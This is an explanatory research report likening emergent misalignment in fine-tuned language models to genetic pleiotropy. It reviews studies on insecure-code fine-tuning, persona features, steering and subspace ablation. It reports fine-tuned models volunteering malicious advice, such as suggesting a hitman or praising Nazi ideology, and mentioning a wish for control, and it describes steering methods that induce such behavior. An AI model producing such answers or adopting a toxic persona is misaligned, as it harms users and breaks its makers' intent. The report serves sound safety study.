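# Pleiotropy and emergent misalignment: predicting when narrow fine-tuning changes a language model broadly

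## Background: narrow training, broad change and pleiotropy

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. They or their customers then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a far smaller set of examples to suit it to one job. People usually expect fine-tuning to improve the model at that job and leave the rest of its behavior roughly unchanged. In early 2025, however, researchers reported that models they had fine-tuned to write computer code with security holes also gave violent advice and praised Nazi ideology in answer to questions unrelated to code. They named the effect emergent misalignment, "misalignment" being the field's word for behavior that departs from what a system's makers and users want.

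A single mutation can change several characteristics of an organism, including some with no obvious connection to each other. Biologists call this pleiotropy. They have studied for more than a century how to count the characteristics a mutation affects, and why some characteristics vary together while others vary independently. Emergent misalignment raises much the same questions about language models.

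### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple arithmetic units ("neurons") with connections between them. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the weights start out random, and training adjusts them in trillions of tiny steps as the model tries to predict the next word of real sentences. Activations are numbers the model computes afresh for each text it processes, while the weights stay fixed. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of these models, gave the magazine the hypothetical example of a neuron that activates when the model is about to produce French.

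Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and goes on adjusting them. The dataset usually consists of prompts *x*, each with a desired response *y*, and the training loss is a number that is high when the model gives those responses a low probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ is all the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the *t*-th piece of the response, given the prompt and the pieces before it. At each step, an algorithm changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. By the end of training, the weights have moved from θ to θ + Δθ. The loss has no term for anything outside the dataset. If all the examples are code, training neither rewards nor penalizes the model's answer to a question about marriage, so any change in that answer is a by-product of Δθ.

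Many experiments freeze the original weights and train only a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Suppose the weights between two layers form a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA uses *W* + *BA* instead, where *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. At *r* = 1, the smallest choice, training sets only 8,192 numbers. Limiting the change to the weights in this way does not necessarily limit the change in behavior because, as *Model Medicine* (2026) points out, the added parameters interact with all the existing ones.

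### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that started the field. They first made the work public in February 2025 and later published it in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the response is code with a security vulnerability, without comment or explanation. The team had removed any mention of security from the requests. The training worked as intended, and on held-back tasks of the same kind the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did.

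Researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, came to investigate further almost by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They had been studying whether models can describe habits picked up in fine-tuning. Asked to rate itself from 1 to 100, the insecure-code model gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40. Jan Betley mentioned this to Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist in Warsaw, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. The strange answers appeared only when the researchers later asked innocuous, open-ended questions.

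The main test consists of eight such questions. Six ask about the model's wish, its philosophical thoughts on humans and AIs, what it would do as ruler of the world, guests for a dinner party, gender roles and ways to make a quick buck. In the other two, the user says they are bored or have had enough of their husband. The team sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so answers to the same question varied. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge screened out incoherent text. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. One answer to the bored user suggested going through the medicine cabinet for expired pills, and one answer about the husband recommended a hitman.

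The 20% figure is an average over questions that the team selected, and Quanta Magazine gives a rate of 5.9% on a larger set. The breadth of the effect is still in dispute. A referee in the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the article objected that models other than GPT-4o mostly stayed at 3% or less on the preregistered questions, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports signs that the effects differ between training datasets.

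The rate also depends on the model and the wording of the test. Betley and colleagues found almost no misaligned answers in weaker models and about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every insecure-code model, including ones that had looked unaffected under the plain questions. Models trained on a second dataset, made of number sequences with many figures such as 666 and 911, also gave more misaligned answers when the format of the test question was closer to that of the training examples. A single percentage therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular test, and a model that shows no emergent misalignment may still show it when questions are asked in a different format.

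The loss of safety training during fine-tuning cannot fully explain the effect, because the effect also appears in models that never had safety training. Betley and colleagues saw it in a base model, meaning one that has had no such later training. However, this model answered every question with code, so the team had to embed the test questions in a programming task, and the same referee thought this too close to the training data to count. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, also found the effect in models without safety training, as well as after reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. The effect doesn't need a large change to the weights either, since other groups have produced it with a single adapter of rank 1.

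### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find out what in the data mattered. Models trained in nearly the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. "Jailbroken" models, which were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, showed a different kind of damage from the insecure-code models. They complied with harmful requests but did not volunteer malice in answer to harmless questions. The insecure-code models did volunteer malice, though they typically still refused explicit harmful requests.

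In the third and most informative comparison, the team kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user explicitly asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this data did not show similar misalignment on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent in the training examples, not just the content of its messages, produces the effect. One referee in the *Peer Review File* found this too anthropomorphic. On that referee's reading, the mention of a class may simply act as a strong benign cue that ties what the model learns to similar contexts, while the learning from the bare requests spreads because they contain no such cue.

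Later experiments give the referee's reading some support. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models from the educational control still write insecure code about as often as the others. A one-line instruction about teaching a class on cybersecurity also brings back misaligned answers in a small fraction of cases, though it has no such effect on the original model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reran the control on GPT-4.1. When a Claude model had written the code, the educational version gave 0.6% misaligned answers under the standard test and 7.3% when the prompt resembled the training requests. Most of the latter came from two questions, one about gender roles (20.5% misaligned) and one about being ruler of the world (25.2%). When GPT-4.1 had written the code, the rate under the same prompt was only 0.05%. So the educational framing seems sometimes to prevent the effect and sometimes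 only to suppress it until the prompt contains a cue, depending on who wrote the code.

These results are a problem for forecasting side effects, because two models can learn the narrow task about equally well and still differ greatly in what else changed. A model's performance on the narrow task is therefore weak evidence of how far the change has spread.

The coding task and the misalignment also developed at overlapping times in training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on either secure or insecure code and tested them every 10 steps. The code written by the two groups began to differ before step 40. Their answers to the misalignment questions began to differ at around step 40, and coding performance kept improving afterwards, so stopping early enough to avoid the misalignment would have meant giving up much of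 the coding task too.

### Pleiotropy

Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, defines pleiotropy as one gene or one mutation affecting multiple traits. A trait is any observable characteristic of an organism, such as height, blood type or the concentration of a molecule in a tissue. The German geneticist Ludwig Plate formally defined pleiotropy in 1910, but Gregor Mendel had noticed an example by 1866. In his peas, brown seed coats went with violet flowers and white seed coats with white flowers, and he attributed this to a single hereditary factor.

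Cystic fibrosis is a human example of pleiotropy. Mutations in one gene, *CFTR*, cause lung disease and also make most men with the condition infertile. The gene encodes a channel that lets chloride and bicarbonate pass through cell membranes in the lungs, the pancreas, the male reproductive tract and elsewhere. In the airways, losing the channel dries out the cell surface and impairs the clearance of mucus, according to *Loss of SLC9A3 decreases CFTR protein and causes obstructed azoospermia in mice*. About 98% of men with symptomatic cystic fibrosis lack the vas deferens, the pair of ducts that carry sperm, as Crafa, Calogero and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond obstructive azoospermia*. The reason is less certain, and they describe two proposals: thickened secretions may block the ducts, or the faulty channel may keep the ducts from forming properly in the embryo.

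A doctor would not expect missing ducts from studying the lungs alone, but would at least suspect them after learning where in the body the channel works. People who fine-tune a language model lack roughly this kind of knowledge about it.

Strictly speaking, Zhang notes, pleiotropy is a property of mutations, and it becomes a property of a gene only when the mutation in question abolishes everything the gene does. *CFTR* shows why the distinction matters. Some men carry a milder combination of mutations in it and lack the vas deferens without having any symptoms in the lungs or the gut, according to *Prevalence of CBAVD in azoospermic men carrying pathogenic CFTR mutations*. The gene is the same and the effect is narrower. (Geneticists also sort pleiotropy by mechanism, according to whether a mutation reaches its several traits separately or reaches one through another.)

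### Organisms and models side by side

The comparison pairs four things from genetics with four things in a fine-tuned model. None of the pairs is exact.

| In an organism | In a fine-tuned model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Weight update (Δθ) | A mutation is usually one small, undirected change; an update adds up many steps, each computed from examples to lower the loss |
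| Trait | Behavior measured by a fixed test | The measured rate shifts with the wording and format of the test |
| Selection | Training loss | Selection acts on a population over generations; the loss acts on one model during one training run |
| Genetic architecture: which genes affect which traits, and how strongly | Internal organization: which weights and activations support which behaviors | Researchers can read every weight of an open model, but mostly do not know what each one does |

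Studies of pleiotropy and emergent misalignment are most alike in their experimental design. In reverse genetics, a researcher makes a known mutation and then measures a set of traits. Because the researcher made the change, any difference in the traits is an effect of it. Zhang prefers this approach for estimating pleiotropy because the alternative, working back from trait differences to regions of DNA, can mistake two neighboring mutations for one. The insecure-code experiment has the same design. The team made a known change to a model, asked the changed and unchanged models the same questions, and compared their answers. The trouble with prompt formats also has a counterpart in biology, where researchers often count one trait in two environments as two traits.

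Selection is the weakest row in the comparison. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training within a single run is a kind of development, and that selection happens among whole models, when people copy some, modify them and abandon others. Its table of correspondences therefore lists fine-tuning under reproduction. This is a fair objection to any claim that training *is* natural selection. It is a weaker objection to a comparison about pleiotropy, because a mutation affects traits in the individual that carries it, whether or not any selection follows. The objection is stronger when a prediction about models is based on a result about populations, such as how one trait responds when breeders select on another.

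The first row has its own problem, because findings about random mutations may carry over badly to fine-tuning, in which an algorithm aims the changes at a target. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests more than one way for a model to reproduce, including one in which the model's weights serve as its genome and the offspring receives a mutated copy. In its experiments with small models, mutating the weights broke the copying process, and populations either collapsed or survived by switching mutation off. It suggests copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy instead, which is evidently very different from damaging the weights at random.

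Other writers have also drawn analogies between biology and models, but they disagree on what corresponds to what. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that researchers should study a model's training history as biologists study an organism's ancestry. *LLM DNA* uses "DNA" to mean a compact mathematical summary of a model's behavior, not its weights. *Model Medicine* is closest to the subject of this report. It observes that fine-tuning a model for medical questions alters parameters that also encode basic language, common sense and safety training, whereas organisms arrange their heritable information in layers. This describes the worry well. But *Model Medicine* also says that every weight takes part equally in every computation, and whether trained models have so little internal division of labor has to be measured.

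The comparison with pleiotropy is a way of forming hypotheses. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any measure from the study of pleiotropy predicts emergent misalignment, so a finding about peas, yeast or mice is not by itself evidence about a language model. Such a finding can suggest which quantity to look at in a model and what to expect if the likeness holds. Biology also has no finished theory to borrow. Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020), in *From genotypes to organisms*, describe the mapping from genotypes (organisms' genetic make-up) to phenotypes (their traits taken together) as arguably the next major missing piece of a predictive theory of evolution. They consider it an open question whether the traits of whole organisms can be predicted from the fine structure of the space of genotypes.

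### What a forecast would need

A recent experiment shows why broad changes from narrow fine-tuning are hard to predict. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from keeping their friends. After this training, the models never discouraged friendships in tests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the rubber-duck manner, and the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three such characters and both models, the untargeted habit rose from 0% to between 23% and 93%. It did not appear when the models received the same fine-tuning without the earlier documents. Fine-tuning one of the models on a similar but different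 habit, such as explaining science like a teacher, left the untargeted habit at 10% or below.

Inspecting the fine-tuning data in this experiment would have revealed nothing wrong, and neither would running the usual behavioral tests on the model beforehand, even though the link was already in the weights. One simple check would have exposed it. When Hahm and colleagues asked the Ducky model, with no further training, to explain things like a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45% of its answers. That check works if one already suspects an effect on friendships and tests for it. In the insecure-code case, nobody had a reason to suspect anything. It remains an open question what someone would have to measure in the data, the weights or the activations to know before training whether a narrow change will spread, and to which behaviors.

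## How one change reaches many behaviors

Geneticists call pleiotropy horizontal when a mutation affects each trait separately, and vertical when it affects one trait that then disturbs the others. For forecasting, this means that when several effects pass through one intermediate step, a researcher who finds that step can monitor it for early warning of them all, but separate effects have to be monitored individually. Geneticists have a test for telling the two kinds apart, and several groups have run experiments close to this test on fine-tuned models, though not with genetics in mind.

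### From a mutation to its traits

One example of horizontal pleiotropy in Zhang's review is a group of mutations that cut short the human gene *CryAB*. They are associated with both cataracts and dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart stretches and pumps weakly. The eye and the heart both use the gene, apparently for unrelated functions, so the clouded lens doesn't affect the heart.

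In vertical pleiotropy, a mutation causes one effect, which then causes others. The sickle cell mutation makes hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, stick together in long strands after it releases its oxygen. The strands bend the cells into a sickle shape, these cells clog the smallest blood vessels, and organs then get too little blood. Anything that stopped the hemoglobin from sticking together would also prevent the later damage.

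In 2006, He and Zhang published another classification, based on what the gene's product does. Serum albumin, a blood protein, has several molecular functions. It binds fatty acids and toxic waste products and helps oxidize nitric oxide. The enzyme from the yeast gene *HIS7* has only one function, but the cell needs it to make both histidine, a building block of proteins, and purines, which go into DNA. He and Zhang compared yeast genes that matter in many growth environments with genes that matter in few. Both groups had about the same number of molecular functions per gene, but the genes with wider effects took part in more biological processes, and their proteins were found in more parts of the cell and had more interaction partners. So in yeast, wide effects come more often from one function with many uses than from many functions.

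Alzoubi, Desouki and Lercher (2018), in *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy*, reached the same conclusion with computer simulations of metabolism in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. They counted how many of the substances a cell needs for growth become scarcer when a gene stops working. Disabling the *E. coli* gene *purB* affected 18 of the 50 substances. Its enzyme catalyzes two reactions. Blocking only one affected 16 substances, and blocking only the other affected 10. Across all genes, the most damaging reaction accounted for over 97% of a gene's pleiotropy in both species.

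*HIS7* also shows that a gene can have one function without its pleiotropy being vertical, although people often pair the two ideas. The missing enzyme causes the histidine and purine shortages separately, and the histidine shortage does not cause the purine shortage. A language model could easily work the same way, with one internal representation feeding many behaviors and no behavior causing another.

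### Holding one trait fixed

Zhang describes a test for vertical pleiotropy. Suppose a mutation raises the risk of hypertension and also shortens life. Compare carriers and non-carriers who are alike in whether they have hypertension. If the carriers no longer die earlier, the whole effect on life span ran through hypertension. If the gap is as wide as before, the mutation shortens life in some other way. A gap that narrows without closing means that both are going on. In the simplest case, where effects just add up, the mutation's total effect on trait B is

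$$\text{effect on } B = d + ab$$

where *a* is its effect on trait A, *b* is the effect of A on B, and *d* is whatever reaches B without passing through A. Holding A fixed removes *ab* and leaves *d*.

Alzoubi and colleagues did nearly this in simulations. Cells run many unrelated reactions on a few shared supplies, such as ATP, which provides energy. The researchers made these supplies unlimited and counted again how many substances each gene affected. In yeast, 87.4% of the pleiotropic genes now affected fewer substances, and unlimited ATP alone reduced the count for over half. In *E. coli* the overall figure was 55.3%. Some reductions were modest, as when unlimited NADPH, another shared supply, lowered the yeast average only from 12.1 substances to 11.1. Still, much of what looked like a wide range of separate effects came from a shortage of shared supplies.

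A second test needs no mutations. It uses genetically identical cells, which still differ a little in size and shape by chance. If two traits rise and fall together among such cells, a link between them already exists, and a mutation that changes one will tend to change the other. Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, applied this test to 374 yeast strains, imaging about 800 cells of each. They call pleiotropy vertical when the link already exists among identical cells, and horizontal when only a genetic difference creates it. Both kinds were common, and the links changed with the stage of cell division, drug treatment and mutations. Their definition of "vertical" is broader than Zhang's because it includes two traits that merely share an influence. Zhang objects that the usual relationship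 between two traits is not the same as the relationship between one mutation's effects on them, which can differ from mutation to mutation.

In people, researchers often can't tell horizontal from vertical pleiotropy. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* scores each gene by the number of diseases associated with it, and the score combines both kinds.

Language models are much easier to study. A researcher can hold an internal quantity fixed by overwriting chosen activations while a model runs, without having to find matched individuals. Researchers can also adapt the yeast method by changing only the prompt, not the weights, and checking whether two behaviors change together. Hahm and colleagues ran this kind of check on the Ducky model, but they had built the link between the behaviors themselves. For emergent misalignment, the question is whether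 ordinary training creates such links unintentionally.

### Two explanations of the spread

Researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) describes two explanations, which he calls the inference account and the accumulation account.

On the inference account, training examples work as evidence about who is speaking. A model that has learned from the writing of millions of people has to keep track of what kind of person produced a text, because that helps to predict the next word. One way to write the idea down is to treat the model's answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a mixture over characters *z*:

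$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Training on a dataset *D* then gives more weight to the characters who would have been likely to write it:

$$p(z \mid D) \propto p(D \mid z)\, p(z)$$

Code with a security hole that nobody asked for and nobody mentions is more likely to come from someone malicious or careless than from a conscientious engineer. The same *z* also shapes answers about dinner guests and marriage, so those answers change too. When the user has asked for vulnerable code for a class, a conscientious engineer would write it as well, so the code is no longer evidence of bad character. This fits the milder results of the educational control that Betley and colleagues ran. But the formula is an idealization. It implies that thousands of consistent examples should leave little doubt about who is speaking, yet only a minority of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.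 Perhaps the examples fit a merely sloppy programmer nearly as well as a malicious one, or perhaps fine-tuning doesn't follow the formula that closely.

The accumulation account explains the broad change without referring to a speaker. Training pushes the weights in whatever directions make the narrow task easier. Some of those directions also affect unrelated behavior, and these side effects add up to the broad change.

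In genetic terms, the inference account describes one shared intermediate step, while the accumulation account describes separate side effects, which would be horizontal pleiotropy. This mapping is an inference from the comparison.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Much of the evidence for the inference account comes from GPT-4o's activations, which are long lists of numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the kind of text GPT-4o saw in its first stage of training, because they suspected that the relevant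 features form at that stage.

The team then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and looked for features that had become more active on 44 test prompts. They took the 1,000 with the largest increases and tried each one by "steering", which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model writes:

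$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A feature counted as a cause if adding it (α above zero) made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting it (α below zero) made the fine-tuned copies better behaved. Ten features stood out on this test. The team named the strongest one "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples that include a Nazi war criminal and a villain from fan fiction. The feature is also very active on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a character. Among the models the team examined, the change in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned.

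Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its training text, some of them bad, and that strengthening a bad one is an easy way to make wrong answers more likely. This also makes the character's other habits more likely. OpenAI's rule of thumb, based on this idea, is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

When researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the reasoning it wrote before answering sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". The reward was a single number per answer, which carries far less information about how such a character talks than a written example does, so the model had probably learned the character before this training.

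The ten features have different effects, however. Steering with "toxic persona" makes a model recommend illegal acts more often but does not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire can produce factual errors. The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the training set. Models trained on insecure code more often mention a wish for control, while models trained on bad advice more often give harmful advice. There seem to be several intermediate steps with partly overlapping effects, rather than one that controls all misaligned behavior. Steering is also a crude tool. OpenAI notes that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or stop abruptly, and that subtracting the "toxic persona" feature almost completely removed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

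Other groups have found similar features in open-weight models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found them in four such models, and steering with individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for passages tied to those features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

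Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, varied the training data instead. They had GPT-5 play an evil assistant answering the same kind of user questions, then compared training on these answers with training on merely incorrect advice. In two open models, the evil answers caused strong misalignment and left general knowledge intact, while the incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment. This suggests that character matters more than error. But the evil answers are openly malicious, and it's less surprising for a model trained on malice about health to be malicious about cars. The incorrect advice is closer to the puzzling case, and its effects barely spread here. Su and colleagues also measured persona directions inside their models, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

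### Do different datasets move the same direction?

If narrow fine-tuning changes many behaviors through one representation, models trained on different bad data should change internally in similar ways. Nadaf credits Soligo and colleagues with showing in 2025 that independently trained models converge on nearly the same direction. He checked this on three published versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Other researchers had fine-tuned one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on advice about extreme sports. The three shifts in activations scored 0.90 on an index of how closely they agree, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size.

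Nadaf found a behavioral link as well, using a measure that many of his results depend on. For each test question *q* he holds one misaligned answer *a*⁺ and one aligned answer *a*⁻ of about the same length, and computes how much more probable the model finds the misaligned one:

$$M = \operatorname{mean}\left[\log p(a^+ \mid q)\right] - \operatorname{mean}\left[\log p(a^- \mid q)\right]$$

Training on financial data raised this margin by 51 nats (units of natural log probability) on medical questions, and training on medical data raised it by 11 nats on financial questions.

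Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found much less agreement. Working mainly with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, they extracted one persona direction for each of four datasets and compared them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Retraining on the same code data with a new random seed gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise alone doesn't explain the low values. Before comparing the directions, they whitened the activations, which means rescaling them so that directions along which all text varies don't dominate the result. Whitening lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

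The two studies used different measures, model sizes and fine-tuning methods, so 0.90 and 0.27 do not directly contradict each other. But the apparent convergence clearly depends a lot on the measure. Drake and Eberstadt also report a result that the choice of cosine cannot explain. Removing the insecure-code direction did not reduce misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, but removing that model's own direction did. They conclude that the personas form a partly shared subspace rather than a single common axis.

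*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment, and attributes an apparently instant recovery from misalignment mostly to differences in response length. Nadaf replies that the paper's internal measure is a correlation without a baseline, and that the paper includes no intervention with a matched control. This criticism of the internal evidence seems right, but the response-length finding is still a good reason to distrust small differences between training sets.

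### Removing the persona subspace, and adding it

Nadaf came closest to running the geneticists' test. He first needed to find something to hold fixed, before any bad training had taken place. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response under neutral instructions, then fed the same words back to the model twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Since the words were the same, any difference in the activations came from how the instructions described the speaker. In each of four domains, including code, he kept the four directions that captured most of this difference.

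Call the resulting sets of directions $U_1$ and $U_2$ for two of the domains. Their overlap is the average squared cosine between them:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert U_1^{\top} U_2 \rVert^2}{4}$$

The overlap equals 1 if the two subspaces coincide. For random subspaces it would be about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, because each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers. The average across the four domains was 0.513, or 657 times the random value. The same procedure applied to writing style gave a higher overlap, 0.801, so the persona result is less impressive than it looks. A more informative result is that about 82% of the shared persona subspace lies outside the shared style subspace, so the persona subspace does not just capture style.

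He then fine-tuned the model on bad data while deleting the persona subspace from its activations at every step:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Deleting the subspace reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5%. The subspace partly overlaps with a direction that tracks the model's normal assistant character, but deleting only the part that doesn't overlap also reduced the rate to 0.0%.

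In the reverse experiment, adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time as their strength increased. At least 98% of responses remained coherent. At the greatest strength, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model used for comparison. Adding a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

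So far this looks like a clear case of vertical pleiotropy, because B stops changing when A is held fixed and changes when only A is changed. But the narrow behavior disappeared as well, with the score for following the bad training data falling from 0.902 to 0.000. In Zhang's example, this is like finding that carriers live a normal life span after a treatment that completely disabled the mutated gene. That would show that the treatment works, but not that the mutation shortens life through hypertension. Nadaf acknowledges that his measures of the narrow behavior and of broad misalignment come from the same alignment scores, so anything that improves all the answers will lower both. He cannot tell whether he removed a structure for misalignment or the model's ability to play a bad character.

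A weaker result may therefore be more informative. Nadaf also took a model that had already finished its bad training and deleted the subspace only while it was answering. This leaves the change to the weights in place, as a mutation would be, and holds the intermediate step fixed. It removed 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). Drake and Eberstadt did the same to a 32B model trained on bad medical advice, using that model's own persona direction. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8% when they deleted it from the most effective group of layers, and to 3.1% with less coherent answers when they deleted it from all layers. Random deletions did not help in either study.

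By Zhang's criteria, this result is mixed. Somewhere between a third and most of the effect passes through the persona directions. The rest either takes another route or remains because the block was imperfect, and Nadaf's experiment does not show which.

He also tried deleting the persona subspace from the gradient, the signal that determines how each weight changes, so that the weights he was training could not learn to write along those directions. Misalignment barely changed, from 26.7% of answers without this filter to 26.6% with it. The persona can evidently become more active even when no weights are trained to write to it directly. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes what earlier parts of the model pass along, and existing mechanisms in later parts then activate the persona. The two interventions trained different sets of weights, so the comparison between them is not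 exact. His attempts to edit the subspace out of the weights after training also failed, perhaps for a similar reason.

Drake and Eberstadt show that pushing against an internal quantity also differs from holding it fixed. They trained a 7B model on bad medical advice while continually steering its activations away from the persona direction, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions left the rate the same or lower. Their explanation is that the weights learn to offset a steady push and seem to overcorrect, whereas if the direction is deleted, the weights can't use it to compensate. This is more evidence that the persona direction plays a part in the spread, but it also means that using such steering as a safeguard could increase misalignment.

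### Spreading bad data over more domains

The two accounts also make different predictions about variety in the training data. Suppose the total amount of bad data stays the same but comes from four domains instead of one. If side effects accumulate, the combined effect should be no larger than the sum of the effects from each domain. If the model infers what kind of speaker produced the data, recklessness in four unrelated fields is stronger evidence of a reckless speaker than the same amount in one field, which ignorance could explain.

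Nadaf fixed the total at 230,447 tokens, the word fragments that models read. For comparison, he trained a separate adapter on each domain's share of the data and added the four adapters together without further training. The model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers a log-probability 12.6 nats higher than the summed adapters did. He also tested a harmless mixture of equal size and variety, because variety alone might move the measure. The harmless mixture moved it by 115 nats and the harmful one by 128, which leaves 13 nats attributable to the harmful content of the data.

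This modestly supports the inference account. The gain is well below the size Nadaf set in advance as meaningful, and it depends on counting only the misaligned answers. On the full margin *M*, which also includes the aligned answers, the bad mixture was 9.2 nats below the mechanical sum, though still 6.3 above the harmless mixture. In the judged answers, the bad four-domain mixture was misaligned 26.9% of the time, against an average of 15.4% for single domains, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). A mixture of just code and financial data reached 41.0%, so adding domains did not reliably increase misaligned behavior. The harmless mixture was misaligned only 1.0% of the time, which shows that variety does not produce misalignment without bad data.

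All of Nadaf's results come from one 14B model and one fine-tuning method, and one result fits poorly with his own account. Models trained on the educational version of the insecure code were misaligned slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than models trained on the insecure code itself (1.8% to 5.2%). He does find the expected difference in the first step of training, but not in what the trained models wrote. The educational control is the best-known reason for thinking that perceived intent matters, and its result did not reproduce in this model.

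### Features that overlap

A more specific version of the accumulation account starts from how models store information. A model seems to represent far more features than it has dimensions to put them in, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. The features then cannot all be at right angles to each other. If two of them have directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1, with an angle θ between them, then pushing the activations along $f_1$ by an amount α also changes the reading on $f_2$:

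$$\Delta_2 = \alpha \, f_1 \cdot f_2 = \alpha \cos\theta$$

On this account, fine-tuning that strengthens a feature for insecure code would also partly activate nearby features. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Minegishi and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) that how close features are to each other predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

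Accidental overlap would be too weak to do this by itself. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014, so a push along one would move the model only about 1.4% as far along the other. For training on insecure code to make a model praise dictators, either many small overlaps would have to add up in the same direction, or harmful features would have to be much closer together than they would be by chance.

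If harmful features do lie close together, one plausible reason is that the same people and characters exhibit them in the training text. But then the two accounts begin to merge, because a "persona" might be just a neighborhood of features that tend to occur together. This weakens one of Nadaf's main arguments. He treats the link's existence before fine-tuning as evidence for the inference account, but the angles between features also exist before fine-tuning. Deleting a subspace would also block the spread if the overlapping features lay in it. Because deleting random directions did nothing, his experiments are strong evidence against side effects scattered across the model, but much weaker evidence against overlap concentrated in one region. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning shifts activations in moderately to highly similar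 ways on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, which is also expected under either account.

A prediction of the inference account has also failed. Nadaf says the strongest form of the account implies that the weights can move along the persona directions with almost no increase in the model's original training loss, which would explain why a character changes so easily. He looked for such a direction and found none. The loss rose about seven times as steeply along the persona directions he tested as along random ones.

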